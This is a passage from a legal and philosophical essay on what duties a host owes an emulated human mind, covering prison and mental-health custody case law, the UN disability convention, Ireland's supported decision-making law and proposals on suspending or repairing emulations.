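Singer's view would in principle allow someone to own an emulated person if the results were good enough, but on Regan's view and on Cochrane's account of liberty, nobody could own her or make her work against her will. On Francione's argument, a promise to treat her well would protect her little while she remained her host's property. In a country whose courts would treat emulations as equipment, every new one would be someone's property from the start, whatever her host intended. An abolitionist therefore has good reason to oppose making emulated people there until the law changes. Such a temporary ban should not be a reason to delete those already running, who would need hosting and protection in the meantime.

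## Prisoners and involuntary patients since the 1970s: duties that come with control

An emulated person would need a host even if nobody could legally own her. Prisoners and patients on locked wards are in a similar position. They belong to no one and keep many of their rights, but they can't cook a meal or see a doctor unless the staff let them. Since the 1970s, courts have held that whoever takes away a person's ability to look after herself must provide for her. Brambell thought much the same about farmers and their animals, but prisoners and patients, unlike animals, could sue.

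### Care for people who cannot leave

In November 1973 a bale of cotton fell on J. W. Gamble, a Texas prisoner, while he was unloading a truck for the prison. Over the next three months medical staff saw him 17 times and treated his back with rest, painkillers and muscle relaxants. The prison ignored a doctor's order to give him a lower bunk. When he said he was in too much pain to work, a disciplinary committee put him in solitary confinement. He sued with a handwritten complaint.

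In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the US Supreme Court explained that a prison must provide medical care because a prisoner can't get it anywhere else. The Court quoted an older ruling that the public must care for a prisoner who "cannot by reason of the deprivation of his liberty, care for himself". Prison staff therefore violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment if they show "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's serious medical needs. The rule covers guards who keep a prisoner from the doctor as well as doctors who neglect him.

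A careless mistake does not break the rule. Gamble thought he should have had an X-ray, but the judges called that a matter of medical judgment and threw out his claim against the prison's chief doctor. Justice Stevens dissented, partly because the test depended on officials' state of mind rather than the quality of care. In 1994 the court confirmed that an official is liable only if he knows of a serious risk and disregards it. That would be a bad rule for the emulated bookkeeper, because a host could avoid liability by never checking her for faults.

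Nicholas Romeo, a 33-year-old man with the mental capacity of an 18-month-old child, could not talk or write a complaint. After his father died in 1974, his mother could no longer manage him, and a court committed him to Pennhurst, a state institution in Pennsylvania. In a little over two years there, he suffered at least 63 injuries, some from his own violence and some from other residents. His mother sued on his behalf.

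In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that Nicholas Romeo, who had been involuntarily committed to a state institution, had a right to reasonably safe conditions, freedom from unreasonable physical restraint, and the minimal training needed to secure both. The state had already conceded that it owed him food, shelter, clothing and medical care. The Court recognized that safety and freedom conflict, since an institution can't prevent all violence if it lets residents move about. It told courts to ask only whether a qualified professional had in fact exercised professional judgment, and to presume that the decision was valid. Professionals would not have to pay damages if a lack of funds kept them from meeting professional standards.

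Romeo's case would entitle the bookkeeper to more than Gamble's would. Her host would have to protect her from hackers and hostile emulations, and it might have to teach her to manage her own settings so that it didn't need to lock them. But courts should not defer to professionals in her case as much as they did in Romeo's, because emulation hosting has no established profession yet and the first experts would probably be the host's own engineers. She can also tell a judge which treatment she prefers, which Romeo couldn't do.

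*DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) limited both precedents. Social workers in Wisconsin had good reason to believe that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him, but they left the boy at home. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the county had not violated his constitutional rights. It reasoned that the state had a duty to provide for Gamble and Romeo because it held them against their will, whereas Joshua was in his father's custody. The county's knowledge of the danger and its offers of help did not create a duty to protect him.

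The reasoning in *DeShaney* supports the bookkeeper's claim that control creates duties. But under its holding, if a private company hosts her, officials have no constitutional duty to rescue her, even with extensive evidence against the company.

### Is a comfortable home a place of detention?

European courts have spent more time on whether someone is detained at all. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to detain people only on listed grounds, including "unsound mind". It also gives every detainee the right to a quick court ruling on whether the detention is lawful.

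The Dutch authorities kept Frits Winterwerp in a psychiatric hospital for years, and courts renewed his detention order without hearing him. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for detaining someone for mental illness. Objective medical evidence must show a real disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to require confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but he won his case because he had never had a hearing.

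A man known as H.L. posed a harder problem because he never objected. He was autistic and could not consent to his care. He had lived with paid carers for about three years when he became distressed at a day centre and was taken to hospital. Legal Action Group's *HL v United Kingdom* notes that the hospital kept his carers from visiting for a time. It treated him as an "informal" patient because he did not try to leave, but staff would have stopped him if he had. The Council of Europe's *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* reports that in 2004 the European Court found that this was detention, and that it was unlawful because Britain had no fixed procedure for admitting compliant patients and gave H.L. no proper way to challenge his stay.

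Ten years later, in *Cheshire West*, the UK Supreme Court extended this idea to ordinary homes. One of the three people in the case was a young woman with a learning disability who lived with a foster mother she loved and had never tried to leave. The judges held by four votes to three that even she was deprived of her liberty. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". Under her "acid test", people who could not consent to their living arrangements were detained if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave, even if they were comfortable and the arrangement was for their own good.

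In June 2026, seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Courts must now consider the whole situation, including the type of restrictions, how long they last, their purpose, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects. People who lack the legal capacity to decide where to live can still give "valid consent" if they understand their situation well enough to know, and to communicate, whether they are happy with it. Where there is serious doubt, nobody may infer that they consent.

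39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026) puts the number of people covered by the old test in England and Wales at about 400,000. Many of them will now lose the independent checks that come with detention. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The judges were answering a question about a draft code of practice, so no losing individual can take the ruling to Strasbourg, but a resident who loses her safeguards could still bring her own case.

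The bookkeeper has full capacity and wants to leave, so if article 5 covers her at all, she should win under either test. (Her host would point out that the article protects *physical* liberty and that she has no body.) The new test would protect her much less if her host could change what she wants. Under *Cheshire West*, a care home could not avoid a finding of detention by making a resident contented. Under the new test, a resident's contentment can mean that the same arrangement is not detention, which leaves the resident with no right to a review. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns assessors that sedatives or fear of the consequences may stop people from expressing their wishes. A host that can edit a mind can prevent objections far more reliably than sedatives can. A court should therefore give the bookkeeper's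 contentment no weight unless her host can show that it did not cause that contentment.

The British judges also criticised the acid test for ignoring limits that come from a person's own condition rather than from anything imposed on her. A host would argue that the bookkeeper can't leave because software needs a server, just as someone with a severe physical disability may be unable to walk out of a care home. But the guidance gives the example of a person who can't form any desire to leave. The bookkeeper does want to leave and another server could run her, so if the host refuses to transfer her, its refusal is what keeps her there.

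### Five duties for a host

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Nelson Mandela Rules, its minimum standards for prisons, in December 2015. They aren't binding but are much more specific than the court rulings. Prisoners should get free health care of the same standard as people outside get. Only health professionals may make clinical decisions, and prison staff may not overrule or ignore them, as the Texas prison did with Gamble's bunk. Every prisoner must have a chance to complain each day and be able to speak to an inspector without staff present. If the prison rejects a complaint or delays too long, the prisoner may take it to a judge. The rules also protect contact with family, private conversations with lawyers, and complainants who fear retaliation.

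Together with the court cases, these rules suggest five duties for anyone who hosts an emulated person and controls whether she can leave:

1. Continued running. The host supplies enough electricity and computing power for her to live at a normal speed, and keeps a secure stored state. If it wants to stop hosting her, it must carry on until someone else has taken over.
2. Repair. It looks for faults and promptly offers to fix them, and its managers may not overrule the engineers responsible for her care. She may refuse the repair.
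3. Contact with outsiders. She can reach her family, friends and lawyer over a channel that the host can't read or alter.
4. A complaints route. She can complain every day to a body outside the company, which can go to court for her. The host may not suspend, slow or edit her in response.
5. Periodic review. An independent tribunal regularly checks whether there is still a good reason for each restriction on her, and the host has to supply the reason.

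An animal welfare code could also require a host to keep an emulation running and repair her. But there would be no reason for it to include access to a lawyer or a complaints procedure, which are meant for someone who can disagree with her keeper.

The law would also have to specify whether time limits count the time an emulation experiences or the time that passes outside. The Mandela Rules ban solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. A host that ran the bookkeeper at a hundred times normal speed and cut off her contact with others would pass that limit in under four hours, before an inspector could get there. Limits on isolation should therefore be counted in her time, but limits on suspension have to be counted in outside time, because she experiences no time while suspended.

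### Private hosts and lawful reasons

American prisoners' constitutional rights mainly bind the state, but most hosts would probably be companies. The rights can also bind private staff, as the Supreme Court held in 1988 in the case of a private doctor who treated prisoners under a state contract. A company that hosted emulated people for the government might be in the same position, but a company with ordinary paying customers would not. Under American injury law, anyone who takes custody of another person, and so deprives her of normal ways to protect herself, must take reasonable care of her. The bookkeeper could rely on that duty only if a court accepted that she was a person, and even then she might get only damages after the harm was done.

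European law requires states to do more about private wrongs. In 1977 Waltraud Storck's father had her placed in a private German clinic, which kept her locked up for about twenty months, although she was an adult and no court had authorised it. When she escaped, the police took her back. In *Storck v. Germany* (2005) the European Court held the state responsible, partly because the police had returned her and partly because a state must take reasonable steps to stop private detention that it knows about or ought to know about. The court had also ruled against Britain in 2001, in a case rather like Joshua DeShaney's, after social workers left four badly neglected children with their parents for years. If the Convention covers the bookkeeper, Storck's case is her best precedent, because her host would be much like that clinic. But a statute that binds hosts directly would be quicker and clearer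 than suing a government for failing to control them.

In the custody cases, the courts also assumed that there was a lawful reason to confine the person. Gamble was serving a sentence, and Romeo did not challenge his commitment. The bookkeeper has committed no crime and has no disorder that would meet the *Winterwerp* conditions, so even a host that performed all five duties perfectly would be holding her for no lawful reason. Her dependence isn't a lawful reason either. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't confine a harmless person merely because he is mentally ill, if he can live safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. The bookkeeper can't live without a computer, but she could live safely with any willing host.

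The bookkeeper may not find another host. Stanley Johnson was in an English high-security hospital in 1989 when a tribunal found that he was no longer mentally ill. The tribunal wanted a place in a supervised hostel arranged before he was released, but no hostel would take him, and he stayed in the hospital until January 1993. The European Court ruled in 1997 that Britain had violated his right to liberty, because the authorities could delay his release to arrange somewhere suitable, but not indefinitely. On the same reasoning, a host could keep the bookkeeper while she looked for another, as long as the search was genuine and a tribunal set a deadline. When the deadline passed, a hospital could release a patient like Johnson, but a host that stopped running the bookkeeper would be ending her life or suspending her, so the state would need to provide a host of last resort.

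### Suspension, deletion and a fair hearing

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, published in October 2026 by the legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon, gives the most detailed account of how courts might treat suspension. They respond to the objection that rights for AI would stop anyone from switching off a dangerous system. They assume that some future AI systems qualify as natural persons, with a right to "continuity of existence" comparable to the human right to life, but they do not recommend building such systems. Most of their argument applies equally to an emulated person.

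They call suspension an off-switch and deletion a kill switch. A suspended system still exists, so in their view suspension restricts only its liberty. The law already lets states restrict liberty to protect the public, for example through quarantine or the commitment of dangerous patients. It also requires states to use the least restrictive means that will work. If suspension is enough to keep people safe, a state has no good case for deletion.

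Alexander and Simon would let a monitoring system suspend a dangerous AI person at once and hold the hearing afterwards. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. An agent chosen in advance by the AI person and listed in a government register would speak for it while it was unconscious. The board would review the suspension regularly, and each time the government might have to justify continuing it, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. Actual deletion would require a criminal trial under the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries have abolished.

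Schwitzgebel is less confident that rights and safety are easy to reconcile. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he expects that even partial legal protection would seriously hinder attempts to shut down, confine or modify a dangerous system. Hearings and appeals would certainly slow these attempts. But suspending the system first and holding the hearing later removes most of the danger from delay, since a suspended system can't hurt anyone.

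A more serious weakness, at least for emulated people, is the claim that suspension does the person almost no harm. Alexander and Simon compare it to dreamless sleep, and think it may be even less harmful because sleepers age. That may be true of a system with few ties to anyone. But the bookkeeper's father is ill, and if he dies during a month-long suspension, she will never speak to him again. She may also lose her job. A human who slept through the same month would lose just as much.

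#### The month-long pause

The host in the original example wants to suspend the bookkeeper until computing gets cheaper. Alexander and Simon's argument would not allow this, because they justify suspension by the danger to human life, and the bookkeeper endangers nobody. They also leave aside the duties of private parties, so a legislature would have to extend the procedure to companies.

The procedure itself would work well for her. American courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which set this test, the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability payments without a prior hearing, partly because he could recover the money if he won later. The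 bookkeeper could never get back the month with her father. A hearing while she is still running would cost little, and the host would lose only a little money by waiting. She should therefore get a hearing before the pause, and her refusal should be final unless the host can show a lawful ground for pausing her.

In an emergency, such as a fire threatening the servers or malicious code spreading between them, the host could suspend her first. It should tell her agent immediately, place a copy of her stored state with somebody independent and justify the suspension to a tribunal within days. The order should set a date for restarting her unless the host persuades the tribunal to extend the suspension. Without that date, her agent would have to keep bringing cases to get her back, and a host with more lawyers could outlast him.

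Deletion would almost never pass the least-restrictive-means test, because storing her is enough to meet any danger she poses. Alexander and Simon point to Anthropic, an AI company, which has promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That is reasonable evidence that storage is affordable. But such a promise doesn't cover what happens after a company closes, and the bookkeeper's worst risk is that her host goes bankrupt during the pause. If it did, a public archive would have to take her stored state, and the government would have to pay for restarting her.

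Alexander and Simon would also let courts order "retraining" for a dangerous AI person, under close scrutiny, as they can order compulsory psychiatric treatment for humans. For the bookkeeper, that would mean a court-ordered edit to her mind. The UN's disability convention weakens this precedent because it has called into question whether anyone may impose such treatment even on human patients.

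## The disability rights convention since 2006: support in place of guardianship

Courts have traditionally appointed a guardian to make decisions for an adult they find unable to manage her own affairs. The guardian may be able to sell her house, choose where she lives and agree to her medical treatment, even against her wishes. Lawyers call this substitute decision-making. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, favours supported decision-making instead, in which other people help her make and communicate her own decisions. This could suit the emulated bookkeeper, who understands her own life but can't inspect or manage the system she runs on.

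### Article 12

Under article 12 of the Convention, states must recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to exercise them through one's own decisions. States must also give disabled people access to any support they need to exercise their legal capacity, and must protect their equal right to own and inherit property, borrow, and control their money.

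The article requires safeguards for any measure that affects how someone exercises her legal capacity. The measure must respect her "rights, will and preferences", be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit her circumstances and last for the shortest possible time. An independent authority or court must review it regularly.

The drafters did not mention guardianship, so a government could argue that a carefully supervised guardian satisfies all this. Canada took no chances. It entered a reservation to article 12, mainly to protect its systems of substitute decision-making, according to *Is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Impacting Mental Health Laws and Policies in High-Income Countries?*

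### What the committee made of it

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, concluded that states must abolish guardianship. The committee's general comments guide states but don't bind them.

The committee's argument depends on distinguishing legal capacity from mental capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with the circumstances. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and the agency to act on them. States often grant disabled people standing but withhold agency, for example by letting a man own a house but refusing to recognise his sale of it. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills, even when real, never justify taking legal capacity away.

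States have generally taken away legal capacity in one of three ways. Some rely on a diagnosis. Others treat a decision with bad consequences as proof that the person wasn't able to make it. Most modern laws use a functional test, which asks whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The committee objects that states apply this test, which looks much fairer than the other two, in a way that discriminates against disabled people. It also doubts that assessors can accurately judge the inner workings of a mind, and thinks nobody should lose a basic right for failing such a test. A host could inspect an emulated mind far more closely than any psychiatrist can inspect a patient's. That might weaken the objection about accuracy, but it wouldn't answer the objection to taking a basic right away from someone who fails.

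In 2014 the committee listed three features of substitute decision-making: the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; somebody else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decision-maker follows the person's objective "best interests" instead of her own preferences. The committee's one-page correction in 2018, *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum*, changed the "and" joining these features to "or", so a system with any one of them now falls under the ban. States also may not keep such a system running alongside a new system of support.

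Support can mean a trusted friend, a sign-language interpreter, a bank contract in plain language or help with planning ahead. The person may refuse it or change her supporter at any time. It must cost her little or nothing, and a state can't refuse to provide it because it is too expensive. The committee also rejects forced psychiatric treatment and recommends that decisions about a person's physical or mental integrity require her own free and informed consent. On that view, a court could not order the "retraining" that Alexander and Simon would allow for a dangerous AI person.

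When significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about her best interests. If an unconscious woman had refused blood transfusions all her life, her doctors should ask what she would want now, and her history makes the answer fairly clear. This differs less from a best-interests test than it seems to, because English law already tells decision-makers to consider a patient's past wishes and beliefs, though only as one factor among several. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, warns against assuming that the "best" interpretation is the most accurate one. If he is right, the interpreter has to use some judgment of her own, and her view of what is good for the patient could easily re-enter the decision.

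### How support works in Ireland

Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, which the Law Reform Commission publishes in amended form, has been largely in force since April 2023. It offers three levels of help to people such as a farmer in the early stages of dementia who has to decide whether to sell his land.

1. He can appoint his sister as a *decision-making assistant*. She obtains the relevant papers, explains them, finds out what he wants, helps him say it and tries to make sure that the bank and the solicitor act on it. She may not decide for him, and the law treats the decision as entirely his. Either of them can end the arrangement whenever they like.
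2. If he needs more help, he can appoint a relative or friend he trusts as a *co-decision-maker*, and they decide together. She must go along with his wishes unless she can reasonably foresee serious harm to him or someone else. In exchange he gives up some independence, because any decision he makes alone on the matters in their agreement is void.
3. If he can't decide even with her help, a court can appoint a *decision-making representative* to decide on his behalf. The representative must give effect to his will and preferences as far as practicable.

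A functional test determines which level applies. The farmer has capacity if he can understand the information, retain it long enough to choose, weigh it and communicate his choice. Others must take all practicable steps to help him before concluding that he can't. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that he lacks capacity.

A public official, the Director of the Decision Support Service, supervises these arrangements. The Director registers co-decision-making agreements after hearing any objections from the family, then reviews each one after about a year and at least every three years after that. The Director also receives an annual report, which the farmer must approve. Anyone can complain to the Director about a supporter. Using fraud, coercion or undue influence to get someone to make an assistance agreement is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

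The Act is a compromise. Its third level is substitute decision-making under the committee's corrected definition, because a court can appoint the representative against the farmer's will. The Act also requires anyone who intervenes to act for his benefit. Finnerty and Laing (2022) point out in *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* that nobody yet knows how Irish courts will rule when his benefit and his preferences conflict.

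Peru came closer to the committee's view in 2018, when it abolished guardianship based on disability. Adults can choose their own supporters, who may represent them only if the appointment expressly allows it. But a judge can appoint a supporter for someone who still can't express her will after others have made real efforts to learn it.

### What the Irish figures show

Ireland's Act was also meant to end wardship, under which the High Court took over an adult's affairs and appointed a "committee" to manage them. Irish Legal News' *Adult wardship system to continue past phase-out deadline* reports that 2,173 people were wards in April 2023 and 1,602 still were in November 2025. By then the courts had discharged only 250 adults. In March 2026 the government had to change the law so the court could extend the April deadline for reviewing the rest.

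Most of those 250 people did not move to supported decision-making as the committee understands it. The courts appointed a representative for 78 per cent of them, according to The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026). Nine per cent got a co-decision-maker, and 13 per cent left with no formal arrangement because the court found they had capacity. Former wards are probably more impaired than most people who need help with decisions, so this mix isn't representative. But people outside wardship have also made little use of the less restrictive options. The Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* reports more than 2,000 representation orders, while Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* gives only 202 assistance agreements and 185 co-decision-making agreements.

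*Leaving the wardship system*, a study by Ireland's National Disability Authority, includes the experiences of 27 wards, who described a "sense of empowerment" as well as fear of having to make decisions. Only five had completed their discharge, so the study is better evidence about the process of leaving than about life afterwards. The researchers also watched more than 60 discharge hearings. The judges tried to be informal and gave great weight to the wards' wishes, but in about 40 per cent of cases the ward was not in the room.

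This is encouraging evidence about wellbeing, though the sample is very small. It doesn't show that people make better decisions with support, which would take a comparison with similar people who still have guardians. The registration figures also don't measure how often supporters manipulate the people they help. That would be difficult to measure in any case, because someone who has been skilfully manipulated will say that she is happy with her choice.

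If a legislature starts by giving every emulated person a guardian and plans to introduce support later, ending each guardianship may require a separate hearing.

### Coma, psychosis and the supporter's voice

Many doctors and lawyers think the committee went too far. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015) argue in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* that its position threatens the rights of the people it should protect, including their rights to health, liberty and life. They object mainly to the premise that everyone has legal capacity at all times, whatever their mental state. For example, a man in acute psychosis might refuse food because he believes the nurses are poisoning him. If nobody may treat him without his consent, he could die because of a delusion that would have passed in a fortnight. If he attacks a nurse, the same premise makes it hard to justify sending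 him to hospital instead of prison.

*A key not a straitjacket* (2020) defends the goal of ending psychiatric coercion but accepts that countries need interim legislation. In reply to this kind of worry, it argues that forced treatment has become so normal that few people ask whether it is lawful or likely to work. The committee cites patients' accounts of trauma and evidence that forced treatment is ineffective. These are good reasons to use much less coercion, but they don't help the man who won't eat. If he has been ill before, he could have written instructions while he was well, and the committee would let him specify when they take effect. If this is his first episode, he would have no such instructions.

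When a patient is in a coma, the best-interpretation rule specifies what a doctor should look for, but somebody still has to make the interpretation and act on it, and the patient can't choose that person. The committee's solution is therefore hard to distinguish from a mild form of the substitute decision-making it wants to abolish.

The treaty's wording also gives the critics some support. The Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, points out in a report described by Finnerty and Laing that article 12 protects a person's "rights, will and preferences", not just her will and preferences. When someone's preference endangers her life, a state might have to weigh it against her right to life. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar balance in *A.-M.V. v. Finland*, in which a man with an intellectual disability wanted to move to the far north and his court-appointed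 mentor refused. The Essex group thought that England's best-interests law didn't comply with the treaty as it stood but that complying didn't require abolition, which is the more convincing reading of the text.

Supporters can also abuse their position. The Scottish lawyer Adrian Ward, whom Finnerty and Laing quote, worries that we may be "hearing the voice of the supporter rather than that of the disabled person". An official guardian can overrule the person without manipulating her, but he at least has to answer for his decisions, whereas a manipulative supporter can present his own choices as hers. The committee recommends letting third parties challenge a supporter who departs from the person's wishes, and looking for signs of fear, threats or deception in how the two interact. It adds that protection must leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

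The bookkeeper's case does not depend on most of this argument, because she is neither unconscious nor psychotic. Both sides can agree that an adult who can decide with help should get the help and then make the decision. A suspended or badly damaged emulation would raise the harder questions again.

### Is needing a server a disability?

Under article 1 of the Convention, people with disabilities include those whose long-term impairments, "in interaction with various barriers", may keep them from participating equally in society. This draws on the social model of disability. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* explains that the model separates an impairment, a person's underlying condition, from the disability that society adds to it. Steps at a polling station, for example, disable a wheelchair user by stopping him from voting.

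The bookkeeper certainly faces barriers. Her host may keep its diagnostic tools in a format that only its engineers can open, or give her no way to see how much memory she has left. It is much less clear that she has an impairment. One could compare her to a man on a ventilator, since both die if a machine stops. But his lungs have failed, while nothing about her has failed. Biological people also depend on systems they can't inspect, starting with their own brains, and nobody calls a man disabled because he couldn't repair the city's water supply. Needing a server is better described as dependence. (The stammer that she got from errors in the scan is a different matter, and might well count as an impairment.)

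Critics of the social model of disability complain that it neglects what living with an impairment is like. They would have a similar point about an emulation's dependence, because she would still need electricity even if her host removed every barrier.

The bookkeeper's lawyer might still claim that she is disabled, since this could bring her the Convention's protections if the treaty covers emulations at all. But the claim could also hurt her. Irish law lets an adult appoint a decision-making assistant only if she considers that her own capacity is in question or soon may be. The bookkeeper lacks information and access, not capacity, and a host could use a signed document suggesting otherwise against her. A legislature should therefore give emulated people a right to support without requiring them to question their own capacity. The committee similarly wants access to support not to depend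 on tests of mental capacity.

### A risky repair

Suppose the host finds a fault in the software that forms the bookkeeper's new memories. If nobody fixes it, she will probably lose the ability to form them within a year. The host's engineers have written a repair, and they estimate a one-in-twenty chance that it will damage her permanently. Even if the repair works, it will adjust some of the connections behind her older attachments, so she may care less about her father afterward.

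#### Who explains it

The host knows the most about the fault, so it must hand over its fault reports, test results and record with earlier repairs. She should then choose an independent engineer to explain them, and perhaps an old friend to help her think about what matters to her. The Irish Act allows several assistants and lets the person specify whether they must act jointly. Together, the assistants should cover the foreseeable results of repairing now, waiting for a safer version and doing nothing. The engineer should also find out where the one-in-twenty figure comes from, because an estimate based on three tests would be very unreliable.

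The committee wants support to build people's skills so that they need less of it later. The host could help by letting her inspect her own system without the risk of accidentally altering it. After a few years she might need the engineer only for the difficult parts.

She doesn't need a co-decision-maker. Under the Irish rules, appointing one would void any decision about repairs she made on her own, which would leave her with less power than she has now. If she refuses the repair after hearing all this, her refusal stands, although most people in her place would probably accept.

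#### Why the supporter can't be the host

The host may want the repair because a bookkeeper who forms no new memories is worth little, or may want to avoid it because the work is expensive. It may also want to hide that its own update caused the fault. Any of these motives would be the sort of conflict of interest that article 12 forbids. The committee describes how an institution gains all the power over its residents when its director exercises their legal capacity. A host already controls the bookkeeper's surroundings and hardware, and it would then also control the advice she gets about them.

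The Irish Act bars the owner of a care home or mental health facility, and the owner's employees, from acting as a resident's decision-making assistant. The Act also makes it an offence to require a resident to sign an assistance agreement as a condition of staying there. Both rules would be easy to apply to hosts. But the Act makes an exception for an owner or employee who is the resident's spouse, parent, child or sibling, and emulation law should drop it. Otherwise a host could employ a second copy of the bookkeeper and put that copy forward as her assistant on the ground that the two are sisters.

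An emulated friend who runs on the same company's servers is not independent either, since the company can switch the friend off. The supporter should be someone the company can't edit, suspend or remove from its servers.

#### Who checks the supporter

The engineer might take money from the host, or might enjoy trying risky repairs. The bookkeeper can dismiss him, but only if she notices the problem. An office like the Irish Director's could keep a register of supporters, check their finances and hear complaints from her friends. It would have to work faster than the Irish office, which has three months to form a view on a complaint and can extend that to nine. If the bookkeeper ran at a hundred times normal speed, three months in the outside world would be twenty-five years for her.

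The office should review whether the engineer told her the truth and whether anybody pressured her, but not whether she chose well, because then it would be her guardian.

#### If the fault gets worse while she is deciding

If the bookkeeper puts the decision off, she might by then be able to remember an explanation for only ten minutes. This wouldn't disqualify her under the Irish test, since someone who retains information briefly can still have capacity if she retains it long enough to choose. But the host could keep asking until she agreed, just as a laboratory could with restarted copies. Her supporters should therefore keep a record of every answer that the host can't access, and read it to her each time she is asked.

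She could also write instructions now for a time when she can't follow the explanation at all. Without them, her supporters would have to make their best interpretation of her wishes from her past answers and what they know of her. The host might suggest starting an earlier copy of her and asking the copy. The answer would be very good evidence, but getting it would mean creating another person who needs hosting, just to question her.

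#### If the repair changes what she wants

Support is meant to put her preferences into effect, but this repair may alter them. She might wake up content with a change she would have hated when she consented. Neither article 12 nor the committee's guidance settles which preferences should prevail.

Only the preferences she has before the repair should count, because the host could make her grateful for almost any edit, as it could with the patch for her stammer. Her engineer should describe the likely changes in terms of her life, since she will learn more from "you may stop wanting to ring your father" than from a list of altered connections. She can then consent within limits, perhaps by insisting that the host make the repair in small stages and pause after each one, so that she can stop while she still has most of her old attachments.

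She may also sign an instruction that the host must restore her old stored state if she stops caring about her father. Suppose she does stop caring, and the repaired bookkeeper understands what she signed but doesn't want to be restored. The committee lets people decide when an advance directive takes effect, which is an argument for enforcing hers. But it also requires respect for a person's own decisions at all times, and that should take priority here. Restoring the old state would erase everything she has lived through since the repair and replace her wishes by force, which is what the rule of consent was supposed to prevent.

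A dishonest host could exploit this by going beyond the agreed repair and making her too contented to object. Her present wishes should still protect her from another forced edit. But a tribunal could cancel any contract the host obtained from her after the edit, make the host pay for her move to another host, and prosecute the people responsible. Before she consents to the repair, her supporters should warn her that she may no longer want to use the stored state afterwards, and that nobody will be allowed to force her to.

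## One regime or two for human and animal emulations: proposals since 2008

Legislators and courts wrote all of these protections for people and animals with bodies, so lawyers would have to adapt them. Since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, a few philosophers and lawyers have written proposals specifically for emulations. Some of these also cover animal emulations, meaning software that reproduces the working of a non-human animal's brain. Suppose the company that hosts the bookkeeper also runs an emulated mouse. A legislature could pass one law for both or a separate law for each.

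### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for animal emulations. Nobody can yet prove that software suffers, so researchers should assume that an emulated mouse feels what a real mouse would feel, and treat it accordingly. Pinching its simulated tail would be as cruel as pinching a real one. Evidence could overturn this assumption, and in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the example of an emulation whose electrical activity looks nothing like a real animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation wasn't conscious, but it would worry him more because the model would be getting closer to a real brain.

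Emulation also allows better pain relief, because the experimenter can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This wouldn't help a laboratory that is studying pain, and a mouse that feels no pain can still be frightened or lonely. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk Sandberg gave in 2013, adds that an emulated animal might find its virtual world too boring and need a richer one.

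If legislators adopted Sandberg's principle of analogy, they would copy the faults of animal law along with its protections. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most. An emulated mouse with the same legal status as a laboratory mouse would therefore have no protection under the Act. The principle is more useful as a moral rule, because a researcher who follows it has to consider what a mouse feels, regardless of how the law treats mice.

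The same principle leads to very different rules for people. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so Sandberg compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Under any human standard, only a volunteer could undergo it. Once a person's emulation is running, he would give her strict privacy and either legal protection for her hardware or ownership of it, because the hardware is in a sense her body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help keep intruders out. He has also raised the idea of a right to run in real time, so that she can keep up with people outside. The mouse couldn't use most of these protections, because it has no secrets and someone else would have to own its server on its behalf.

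Sandberg also expects early scans to be flawed and to produce brain-damaged people, whom researchers will have a duty to look after. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his argument that if doctors may not end life support for a biological patient in some condition, researchers may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" who use a lot of computing power, teach the researchers nothing and have no realistic prospect of a cure. In *Uploading the Mind*, he told Live Science it was uncertain whether researchers could store such a person and try to make a better version.

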